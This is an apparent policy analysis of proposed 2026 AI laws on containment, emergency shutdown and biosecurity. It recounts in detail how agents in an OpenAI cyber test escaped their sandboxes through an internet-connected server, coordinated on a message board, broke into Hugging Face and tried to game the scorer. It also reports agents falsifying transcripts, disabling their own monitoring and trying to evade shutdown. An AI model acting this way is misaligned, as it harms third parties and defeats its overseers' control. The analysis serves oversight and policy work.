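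Safety advocates had other objections. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, pointed out that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the court would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not from leaving it in use. The draft would also override some state laws. It would bar the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for evaluators or for model safety, so any design mandate would need another act of Congress.

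Hashim nonetheless thought parts of the draft were better than FRONTIER, including its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. He also thought the draft's restrictions reflected Anthropic's fear of an executive branch that had already targeted the company. That fear is a reasonable argument for judicial review, since officials could misuse a power to stop a competitor's or critic's product. But a court can guard against such misuse without delaying an emergency order, by reviewing it soon after it takes effect.

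Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future policy proposals would address some of the other complaints.

### Who should write the standards?

In a September 2026 letter published by ARI (2026), 20 organisations and five individuals asked the Senate to put the government in charge of safety standards. The signatories include Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute. They argue that technology companies have repeatedly shown they can't be trusted to set their own safety rules, and that AI companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They accept that voluntary transparency has brought progress, but say the companies decide how far it goes. They want binding standards and compulsory independent audits.

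The argument for flexible rules is that people still know little about what works. Ziosi describes a dilemma in which acting too early could lock in ineffective rules, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI policy organisation Fathom, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and freezing them won't work. He prefers a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for what happens in practice. AI developers are still working out many of their safeguards, whereas San Francisco's engineers knew how to strengthen a weak ground floor before the city required it.

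Stelling and colleagues graded 12 company-written frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%.

The low scores come partly from wording that commits a company to very little. Under many frameworks, the company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, but it is unclear who decides. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, often because terms such as "severe" had no measurable test. Some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. An auditor can't check compliance with a limit the company never set, so a law that only enforces such frameworks will achieve little.

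The scores measure what companies have written rather than what they do, so a careful company with a poor document may score badly. The benchmark is demanding for such a young industry, and it comes from an earlier proposal by a group that included three of the researchers who worked on the assessment. The assessment dates from 2025, and companies may have improved their frameworks since. But these limits don't explain why companies' frameworks fall so far short of one another. A framework that combined the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

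This gap is widest for governance, where a company that combined the best existing practices would score 75%, against a median of 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Lawmakers could start by requiring internal audits, clear responsibility for safety decisions and a stated limit on risk, without waiting for new research. These requirements would also make the frameworks easier to enforce.

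For risk analysis, however, even the best existing practices together reach only 39%. The case for flexibility is stronger here, because a detailed government rule could lock a poor method into law. A performance requirement that the regulator revises regularly would reduce that risk, but it still needs a working safeguard and a way to test it. Companies' plans for preventing a loss of control are especially thin, because most describe research they hope to do rather than measures they already have. The feasibility of a mandate therefore has to be judged separately for each safeguard.

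## AI agents that leave their test environments: mandatory containment

AI containment means technical limits on what a system can reach while its developer trains, tests or uses it. Developers usually run models in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep programs from affecting anything outside it. Isolation matters most for agents, models that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as running code or opening web pages. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

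### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a set of problems called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company applied weaker safeguards than it does for customers because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It intended to keep the agents offline and apart from one another. But agents could install software in their sandboxes from an internal server that could reach the internet, and they used this server to exchange messages and then to get online themselves.

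Three outside researchers, two from the research group METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack.

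The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. It had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems discussed on the message board. The agents soon found a way to produce the answers without solving the problems, but they wrongly assumed that the automated scorer would also check their method. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions. Either way, the attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the answer.

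The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they took passwords and other credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private collections of code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that they got into an account at another service and the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company. By 19 July they had full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

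### Who noticed, and when

People had several chances to stop the agents before the main attack began on 11 July.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
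| 5 July | A second alert showed that agents had taken control of the internal server | OpenAI took the server offline and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI system had broken in | It did not know whose model was responsible |
| 19–20 July | A third alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity and then to the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI began stopping the tests and told Hugging Face |

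Detection, the first step before decision and action, worked at least three times before the attack. The decision step failed in June. In July, OpenAI repaired the server without understanding what the agents were doing, and the agents found a new way out the day after testing resumed. TEPCO made a similar mistake with its tsunami calculation for Fukushima.

The early signs gave OpenAI about six weeks' warning, but the attack was fast. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports tens of thousands of automated actions over a single weekend. The first break-in came just one day after an agent found usable Hugging Face credentials.

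Better monitoring alone might have prevented the breach. OpenAI had software that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but had not applied it to these tests. The company says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but attacks are easier to recognise after they have happened, and OpenAI used hindsight to improve the monitors for its investigation. An alert would also have helped only if staff had stopped the test, which they didn't do in June.

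### How often it happens

In June, the same month as the alert, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

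By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). If all 19 happened after the start of May, that is about 3.5 a month, or roughly 40 a year at one company. This rate is a rough guide to how often agents overstep their limits, and it includes cases that were not escapes.

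The true number is probably higher. OpenAI can only publish what it has noticed, and it decides what counts as a case, so an attack by 700 agents may count as one. The fall after June may also be misleading, because news of the Medicare breach took at least two months to reach the government and later incidents may not be known yet. Platformer notes that OpenAI published more detail about the Hugging Face attack than the law required, so a more secretive company could look safer.

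The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more similar incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic has disclosed escapes by agents trying to cheat on tasks. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. In August, OpenAI (2026) said that two outside firms testing its models had also seen activity go beyond the intended limits.

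Small breaches are therefore frequent, but a mandate would mainly aim to prevent a rare severe one, such as an escape that disabled hospitals or a power grid. No published case appears to have come close to SB 53's thresholds for a catastrophe, but this is weak evidence of safety. Even if one case in seven were severe, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no severe cases in the first 19. The proportion of severe cases could also rise as models become more capable.

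### A hazard that can interfere with its own monitoring

An AI system may be able to alter the records and software that people use to monitor it. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the agent transcripts it evaluated. In October, OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

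The details of the July evidence make the percentage less alarming. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes the falsified entries as small tests that were easy to spot. The investigators found no sign that agents had managed to alter the original transcripts. The agents mostly tried to fool the automated scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, but false entries still mislead anyone who relies on them.

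Human investigators also depend on AI to read the records. METR had more than a thousand very long transcripts and gave much of the analysis to AI agents that it called "often-unreliable". Commenters on the forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* pointed out that the analysis mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the attack. They also cited a case in which the AI analyst failed to make clear that another agent's behaviour was malicious. If a model tends to excuse behaviour like its own, a monitor that uses it can miss misconduct by similar agents.

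In the p × L test, this lowers m, the chance that monitoring averts the loss. It strengthens the case for a safeguard that works without detection, but only if the agents can't defeat that safeguard too. Unlike an earthquake, an agent can search for weaknesses, and the July agents spent days looking for gaps in their sandbox. Removing a connection is safer than filtering it, because a filter can contain mistakes that an agent could find.

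### What a containment rule could demand

OpenAI's rules, which it tightened in stages after July, show what a mandate might contain. In August it paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its research systems. On 20 September, a research model still found a gap in a network filter and got out of a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the resulting rules in November.

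The simplest rule is to block live internet access during training. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models now use a stored copy of the web instead. This is a design-level safeguard because it works even if nobody is watching. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also added monitoring as a backup, which automatically stops the job if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

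A law could require an offline environment or set a performance requirement, for example that no single failure may let a model in training reach the internet. Reactor designers already follow a similar rule, and OpenAI says its new network controls have the same aim. The performance requirement is more flexible, but inspectors need a way to check that it is met.

Continual testing can reveal weaknesses in containment. OpenAI uses its strongest models to attack its own containment, and *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that they found escapes from reinforced virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. A company can fix such weaknesses before a model in training exploits them. But a new model may be more capable than the one that tested its sandbox and may find weaknesses that the tester missed, so a mandate should require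 fresh tests as capabilities grow.

The third possible demand is a safety case. For containment, its main claim might be that a model can't reach the internet during training. The developer would support this claim with a list of every connection to the sandbox, the results of attempts to break out, and an explanation of which barriers would still hold if one failed. A reviewer would look for connections missing from the list and for untested assumptions.

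OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. Each step gives the model more access, so the safety case has to change. In research, it can rest mainly on the sandbox. Once staff use a model for real work, the model needs access to real files and systems, so the developer must rely more on evidence about how it behaves. The MONITOR Act's pre-release approval would not have covered the main model in July's escape, a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

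### What containment costs

OpenAI says its response to the attack took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and research delays. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many other jobs had to wait until the company moved them to more secure environments. In November, OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

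It has published no total. The two pauses lasted about 25 days altogether. As a rough estimate, a developer that spends $10 billion over three years, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for the largest companies, spends about $230 million in that time. The real cost would be lower if only part of the work stopped, as at OpenAI, or higher if late releases lost customers.

Suppose containment costs such a developer $230 million a year, monitoring averts half of the expected loss, and containment averts half of the rest. Containment then saves a quarter of the expected loss (p × L), so it is worth its cost only if that loss exceeds $920 million a year. A $1 billion breach would have to happen almost every year to justify containment, while a $100 billion breach would need a yearly chance of only about 1 in 110. At 40 cases of misbehaviour a year, that is one disaster in about 4,400 cases, and 19 published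 cases are far too few to rule out such a rate.

However, most of that cost was for a retrofit. A company that builds offline training environments from the start doesn't have to stop work to install them. If the ongoing cost were $50 million a year, a 1 in 500 yearly chance of a $100 billion breach would justify containment.

Monitoring also costs money. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's new system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. At that rate, monitoring $1 billion of computing would cost $200 million, nearly as much as the two pauses in the example.

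### Is voluntary containment enough?

OpenAI has made real sacrifices without a law requiring them, and it let outsiders examine an embarrassing failure. It has also promised to develop safety standards with other leading companies, with or without government support. If every developer did the same, a mandate might add little except paperwork.

But OpenAI acted only after its agents had attacked another company. It already had stronger safeguards in July but had not extended them to all of its internal tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that much of OpenAI's main safety document dated from 2023. It also reports Anthropic's position that its own guardrails prevent the behaviour that might require such a pause. Anthropic may be right, but its customers and others on the internet have no independent way to check. A company that slows down to improve containment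 also risks losing business to one that doesn't, and a common legal minimum would reduce that risk.

Lawsuits give companies another reason to be careful. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). But the attack also shows two limits of liability that Shavell identified. Hugging Face didn't know whose model had broken in until OpenAI told it, so a less open developer might have escaped a lawsuit. Damages for a limited theft of data would also be far smaller than the harm a worse escape could cause, and that harm might exceed what any developer could pay.

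### Agents that need access

A stronger objection is that an agent can't do much useful work without access to outside systems. Customers want agents to browse, send email and use company software, and developers want to train them on realistic tasks. OpenAI left the opening in its sandboxes because some tasks required software packages or web pages.

Isolating an agent can contribute to escape attempts. In May, one agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files that its sandbox blocked. It kept trying to complete the task and eventually attempted to get around the block. A developer that takes a training environment offline therefore also has to remove tasks that depend on the internet, or reward agents for reporting that they can't finish. OpenAI says it is now training models to stop safely in such cases.

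These are good reasons not to require the same containment everywhere. Released models have other protections, and OpenAI found that agents in ExploitGym could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when run with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. The strictest rules should apply to training and to tests with reduced safeguards, where a model's behaviour is least certain and no customer is waiting for the result. A stored copy of the web preserves much of the realism but not all of it, so agents may be somewhat worse at live tasks. Developers can allow live access later, once they have evidence about how a model behaves.

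### Could a safety case give false assurance?

OpenAI had tested and approved its sandbox before July. Anyone writing a safety case in June would probably have concluded, wrongly, that the agents couldn't reach the internet, because nobody knew about some of the weaknesses the agents exploited. Fukushima's licence was similarly wrong about how high a tsunami could be. A polished document can also make managers less willing to believe a warning.

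OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, accepts part of this objection. The company wants to require structured safety documentation before a frontier training run can continue if it uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But it calls full safety cases an aspiration. It says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

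A safety case is more useful if it includes, in advance, the conditions that would prove it wrong. If OpenAI had specified in its safety case that any unexplained internet access invalidated the argument, the team that saw such access in May would have had grounds to halt the work until someone reviewed it, and the on-call staff in June would not have had to judge for themselves whether the test was still safe.

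The reviewer also has to be independent. OpenAI chose which dates METR could investigate and could remove confidential information from METR's report. It did not give METR access to the main model involved, and the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but it acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its judgments. Critics on the forum wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the US agency that investigates air crashes. Companies are unlikely to grant that voluntarily, so requiring it is one of the clearest benefits of a law.

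The risk of false assurance is therefore a good reason not to accept a safety case in place of containment. The physical limits and the tests provide the protection, and the safety case helps a reviewer find gaps in them.

### Verdict

Agents often overstep their limits, perhaps 40 times a year at OpenAI alone, but nobody yet knows how often a severe breach would occur. The hazard is easy to localize while a handful of companies train the most capable models, provided the rules also cover the outside firms that test those models. Early signs may give weeks of warning, but an attack can develop within a day and agents may interfere with the monitoring. Adding containment to existing training environments has caused weeks of delay, and building it into new ones should cause less. Offline training is feasible and an inspector can test it, although September's escape shows that a barrier can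 fail even after a company has strengthened it. Frontier models therefore warrant mandatory containment during training and high-risk testing, with continual tests and an independently reviewed safety case before each increase in access.

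## Emergency shutdown: a built-in power to stop a model

An emergency shutdown, often called a kill switch, lets people stop a model that has started to do something dangerous, whereas containment limits what a model can reach. The developer has to build the switch in advance, but it protects people only once someone notices the danger and uses it.

A switch therefore makes monitoring more effective but can't replace it. In the p × L test, it raises m, the chance that monitoring leads to a response that averts the loss. Suppose an event has an expected loss of $20 million a year, and detection and decision each succeed 80% of the time. If staff without a proper switch can stop the model in time in only 50% of cases, m is 0.32. A switch that works 95% of the time raises m to about 0.61 and saves $5.8 million a year. If monitoring detects the danger only 30% of the time, the same switch saves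 $2.2 million a year. A law that required switches but not monitoring would waste much of their value.

### How long a shutdown takes

To shut a model down, someone has to detect the danger, decide to stop the model and give the order. The computers then halt, and staff confirm that the model has really stopped. OpenAI has published a time for the halt. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Suppose that agents in a test start attacking another company at noon and that people respond fairly quickly:

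| Step | What happens | Time taken | Clock at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software raises an alert and an analyst confirms that it is real | 60 minutes | 1:00 pm |
| Decision | On-call staff reach a manager with authority, who decides to stop the test | 90 minutes | 2:30 pm |
| Order | The manager finds the right jobs and orders the halt | 2 minutes | 2:32 pm |
| Halt | The central system stops the agents | 35 seconds | Just after 2:32 pm |
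| Confirmation | Staff check that no copy is still running | 30 minutes | About 3:03 pm |

The halt takes up about 0.4% of the time before the agents stop. July's attack on Hugging Face involved tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. At a rate of 20,000 actions in 48 hours, the agents in this example would take about 1,060 actions before they stopped, only four of them during the halt. Halving the decision time would prevent about 310 of these actions.

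These times are made up, except for the 35 seconds, and real ones can be far longer. OpenAI began stopping its tests in July, about three weeks after the security alert of 27 June. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to agents that worked "in some instances undetected for months" to hack other companies.

Letting software decide when to stop a model saves much more time than making the halt itself faster. If a monitor raised the alarm after five minutes and stopped the test itself, the agents would take about 39 actions before the halt. OpenAI's monitoring already halts a model in training automatically when it detects that the model has reached the internet. False alarms cause fairly little disruption in training, where no customer is waiting, but much more for a released model with millions of users. Companies will probably want a person to decide whether to stop a released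 model.

A developer could also design a shutdown that works even if nobody detects a problem. Many reactors hold their control rods up with electromagnets, so a power failure drops the rods into the core and stops the chain reaction. Similarly, a risky AI test could stop every few hours unless someone examined the records and renewed it. This would be a design-level safeguard, though a much weaker one if staff got used to renewing every test without examining the records.

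Stopping the model may not end the danger. Fukushima's reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but three cores still melted because the fuel stayed hot. Likewise, a program that an agent has left on someone else's server can keep running after the agent stops. Staff therefore have to check outside systems as well as their own, which requires telling the owners of those systems quickly.

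### A model that accepts shutdown

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

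A model that accepts shutdown doesn't stall, hide or copy itself elsewhere when someone tries to stop it. Developers try to train models to behave this way, but they can test this only in a sample of situations, and a model may behave differently in others.

An operator's power to stop a model depends on the computers that run it. However the model was trained, the operator can cut off users, end the program or turn off the servers. An inspector can check that these controls work by watching the operator use them.

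However, a model that resists shutdown could act before the operator does. In a statement published by Congressman Ted Lieu, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said that advanced models in controlled tests had tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves onto outside servers to avoid shutdown. If a model copied itself this way, the copy could keep running after the operator turned off the original. Training a model to accept shutdown should make such attempts less likely.

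A mandate should require a shutdown switch that works without the model's cooperation and runs on systems the model can't alter. Evidence that the model accepts shutdown is also useful, but it belongs in the safety case, because nobody can yet verify that acceptance as reliably as they can verify a switch.

### Four proposals for a legal duty

In 2024, the California Legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which would have required developers to have a shutdown capability before they began training a model. Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Transparency Coalition, *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025).

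Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. Lawmakers cited the attack as evidence that AI safety can't depend only on developers' voluntary commitments, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*.

In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). Two days later, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft what became California's November recommendations and asked them to cover a kill switch. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*, describes this as a change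 of position in response to public alarm.

| Proposal | Who must build what | Who may order its use | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Developers of the largest models: a way to shut them down promptly, in place before training | The developer | Conditions in the developer's own safety plan |
| AI Kill Switch Act, House bill | Companies that earn at least $500 million a year from models whose training used over $100 million of computing: a way to stop the model, shut out all users or suspend particular accounts | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence | A "covered incident" has occurred |
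| AI Emergency Button Act, blocked in September 2026 | Companies that sell advanced models in the United States: a kill switch | The company | The system becomes uncontrollable |
| California's recommendations, not yet law | Developers of large AI systems: a shutdown procedure that they can show works | The state | An emergency in which the company refuses to act |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) defines four kinds of covered incident: a model interferes with a lawful shutdown; it hides its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring; it causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through conduct that nobody intended; or it enters a "loss-of-control scenario", in which it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Only the third requires actual harm, so the government could often act before a disaster.

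But the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could therefore argue that the bill does not cover the Hugging Face attack, because it arose in an internal test. The government could reply that Hugging Face's servers were not part of the test. The bill was introduced in response to that attack and should clearly cover it, for example by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

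None of the four proposals appears to set a time limit for stopping the model. The House bill requires companies to confirm "as soon as practicable" that they have carried out an order, and the government must then verify this by an audit, inspection or other review. A performance requirement could be more exact, for example by requiring a company to stop every copy on its own servers within ten minutes of an order.

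### What a government order can add

The government will usually learn of a danger after the company does. The House bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident, then requires the Homeland Security Secretary to consult two other agencies before ordering a shutdown. California's recommendations would shorten the reporting time to 48 hours, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Even 48 hours is too slow for an attack that can develop within a day. The company must therefore be able to stop the model itself, with the government's order serving mainly as a backup if the company refuses.

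A company might defy a shutdown order because obeying is expensive. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about $27 million a day. The House bill's maximum fine for defying an order is $20 million a day, so such a company might lose less by paying the fine. The bill also lets the government seek a court order, but this takes time. Setting the maximum fine as a multiple of the company's daily revenue would remove the financial incentive to defy an order.

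Kennedy's bill has no such backup. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he wanted companies rather than the federal government to be responsible for using the switch. This avoids giving officials a power they could abuse, but it relies on the judgment of the company that would lose money by using it.

### Vague triggers and political abuse

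The triggers attract some of the strongest criticism. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it is dangerously unclear who would use the proposed switches, what they would turn off and when their use would be justified. The House bill specifies who would use them, but its phrase about unintended goals could, read literally, cover an agent that books a flight without being asked. The Secretary also decides whether a response meets the requirement that it be proportionate.

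The bill gives more precise examples, such as a model that subverts its monitoring or gains unauthorised access to its own weights, the trained parameters needed to copy it. Congress could limit full shutdown to events like these and allow only milder measures when just the general phrase applies. A fixed list might miss a new kind of danger, but officials could still slow the model down while they investigated.

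Paul objected that a broad requirement could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. The House bill's thresholds exclude doctors and most software firms, but could still include a large company that sells a product built on someone else's frontier model. That company could reasonably be required to switch its product to another model, but only the firm that runs the frontier model can shut that model down.

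The power to turn off a company's main product could also be a political weapon. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use it. Under the House bill, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer, while the order stays in force. The company can also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. One week of wrongful shutdown would cost a company with $10 billion in annual revenue about $190 million.

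A better rule would make each order expire after, say, three days unless a court extended it.

### Services that depend on the model

A full shutdown would also affect everyone who uses the model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users, including Americans, until the department lifted the controls later that month.

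The usual reply is to require several levels of response. The House bill requires regulators to consider measures such as throttling (slowing the model or limiting access to it), disabling one capability, and moving users to a backup or an earlier version. They must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. In June, disabling the models' ability to find software weaknesses might have been enough, if Anthropic could have done it reliably.

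Throttling also lets people act on weaker evidence. Suppose an alert means there is a 5% chance of a $200 million loss, or an expected loss of $10 million. Shutting the model down for a day would cost $27 million, so managers would probably wait for more evidence. If throttling costs $3 million and averts 70% of the loss, it reduces the expected loss by $7 million and is worth doing immediately. In the noon example, slowing the agents to a tenth of their speed at 1:00 pm would cut their actions before the halt from about 1,060 to 480. An agent that needs only one more action to do serious harm would still have time, so some alerts should trigger a full stop immediately.

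Newsom's September order asked for advice on having an independent organisation verify the switch on an ongoing basis. Regular drills would show which services fail when the model stops, while there is still time to arrange a backup. It would be better to start each drill with a realistic planted alert and time everything until the shutdown is confirmed, because a drill that began with the order to halt would test only the quickest part of the response. Starting with the alert could also reveal mistakes like the one in June, when OpenAI's on-call staff advised letting the test continue.

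For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, four one-hour drills a year would cost at most about $4.6 million in lost sales, and less if it tested one part of the service at a time. Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network, argues in a statement supporting the House bill that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers from those who can't. If he is right, many companies will build switches without a mandate, and a mandate will mainly affect companies whose customers can't tell whether the switch works.

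### Copies that no one can switch off

Developers can stop a model only on computers they control. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, people can run their own copies, which nobody can recall. The House bill applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or similar means, so a developer that only publishes weights may have no duty under it. Lieu stressed the danger from closed-weight models, which developers keep on servers they own or rent (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

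Cloud companies could cut off large copies running on their computers if they first identified them, but they couldn't reach copies on private machines. A shutdown mandate could make the problem slightly worse if a company published its weights to avoid the duty. Protection for open-weight models therefore has to come before release.

Theft or escape creates the same problem for closed models. FindLaw doubts that anyone could shut down an uncontrollable system that had already escaped its constraints. That is a good reason not to rely on a switch alone, but a switch is still useful. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, they were still running on OpenAI's own systems, so the company could have stopped them at any time if the right people had known and decided to act.

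### Verdict

Agents overstep their limits often enough for developers to need a shutdown capability, but nobody knows how often a government would have to order a shutdown. A mandate can be limited to the few companies that host frontier models, although it can't reach downloaded copies. Halting a model takes seconds, but detecting a problem and deciding to act can take hours or weeks, so a switch helps only if monitoring gives enough warning. The switch and regular drills should be cheap for a large developer, but a mistaken shutdown could cost tens of millions of dollars a day and disrupt services that people depend on. OpenAI's system shows that a fast halt is feasible, and an inspector can test it. Hosted frontier models therefore warrant a mandatory shutdown capability with regular drills, in addition to monitoring and containment. Any government power to order a shutdown should have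 precise triggers and prompt court review.

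## Help with biological weapons: safeguards inside the model and at the DNA supplier

Shutting a model down can't take back advice it has already given. This matters especially for biological weapons, because someone who has learned how to make a dangerous virus may no longer need the model. The worry is that AI could help a person without scientific training cause an outbreak that kills thousands or even millions of people. Developers could keep this knowledge out of the model so that it can't answer the person's questions, or DNA suppliers could stop the person when they try to buy the DNA.

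### Do models help beginners in the laboratory?

In the largest laboratory trial so far, models made little difference. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that stand in for producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

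So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that a model makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62.

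*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the records and suggests that the models' own mistakes were part of the reason. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having passed a planning step that needs only a computer, but their notebooks showed that only 29 had gone into the laboratory with a plan that could work. Twelve succeeded at the bench, so the success rate there may have been as high as 41%, not 21%, and lack of hands-on skill may have been a smaller obstacle than it first appeared. The 2026 models no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes.

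*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) also warns against relying on attackers' inexperience for security, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Still, most beginners in the trial failed, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not need to hide their work.

Models help much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that this study had 57 novices and describes a much larger trial of its own. In that trial, 527 teams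 played attackers, and 67 experts helped judge the results blind. Overall, the models' help was below the trial's threshold for concern, and biology was the area of least concern.

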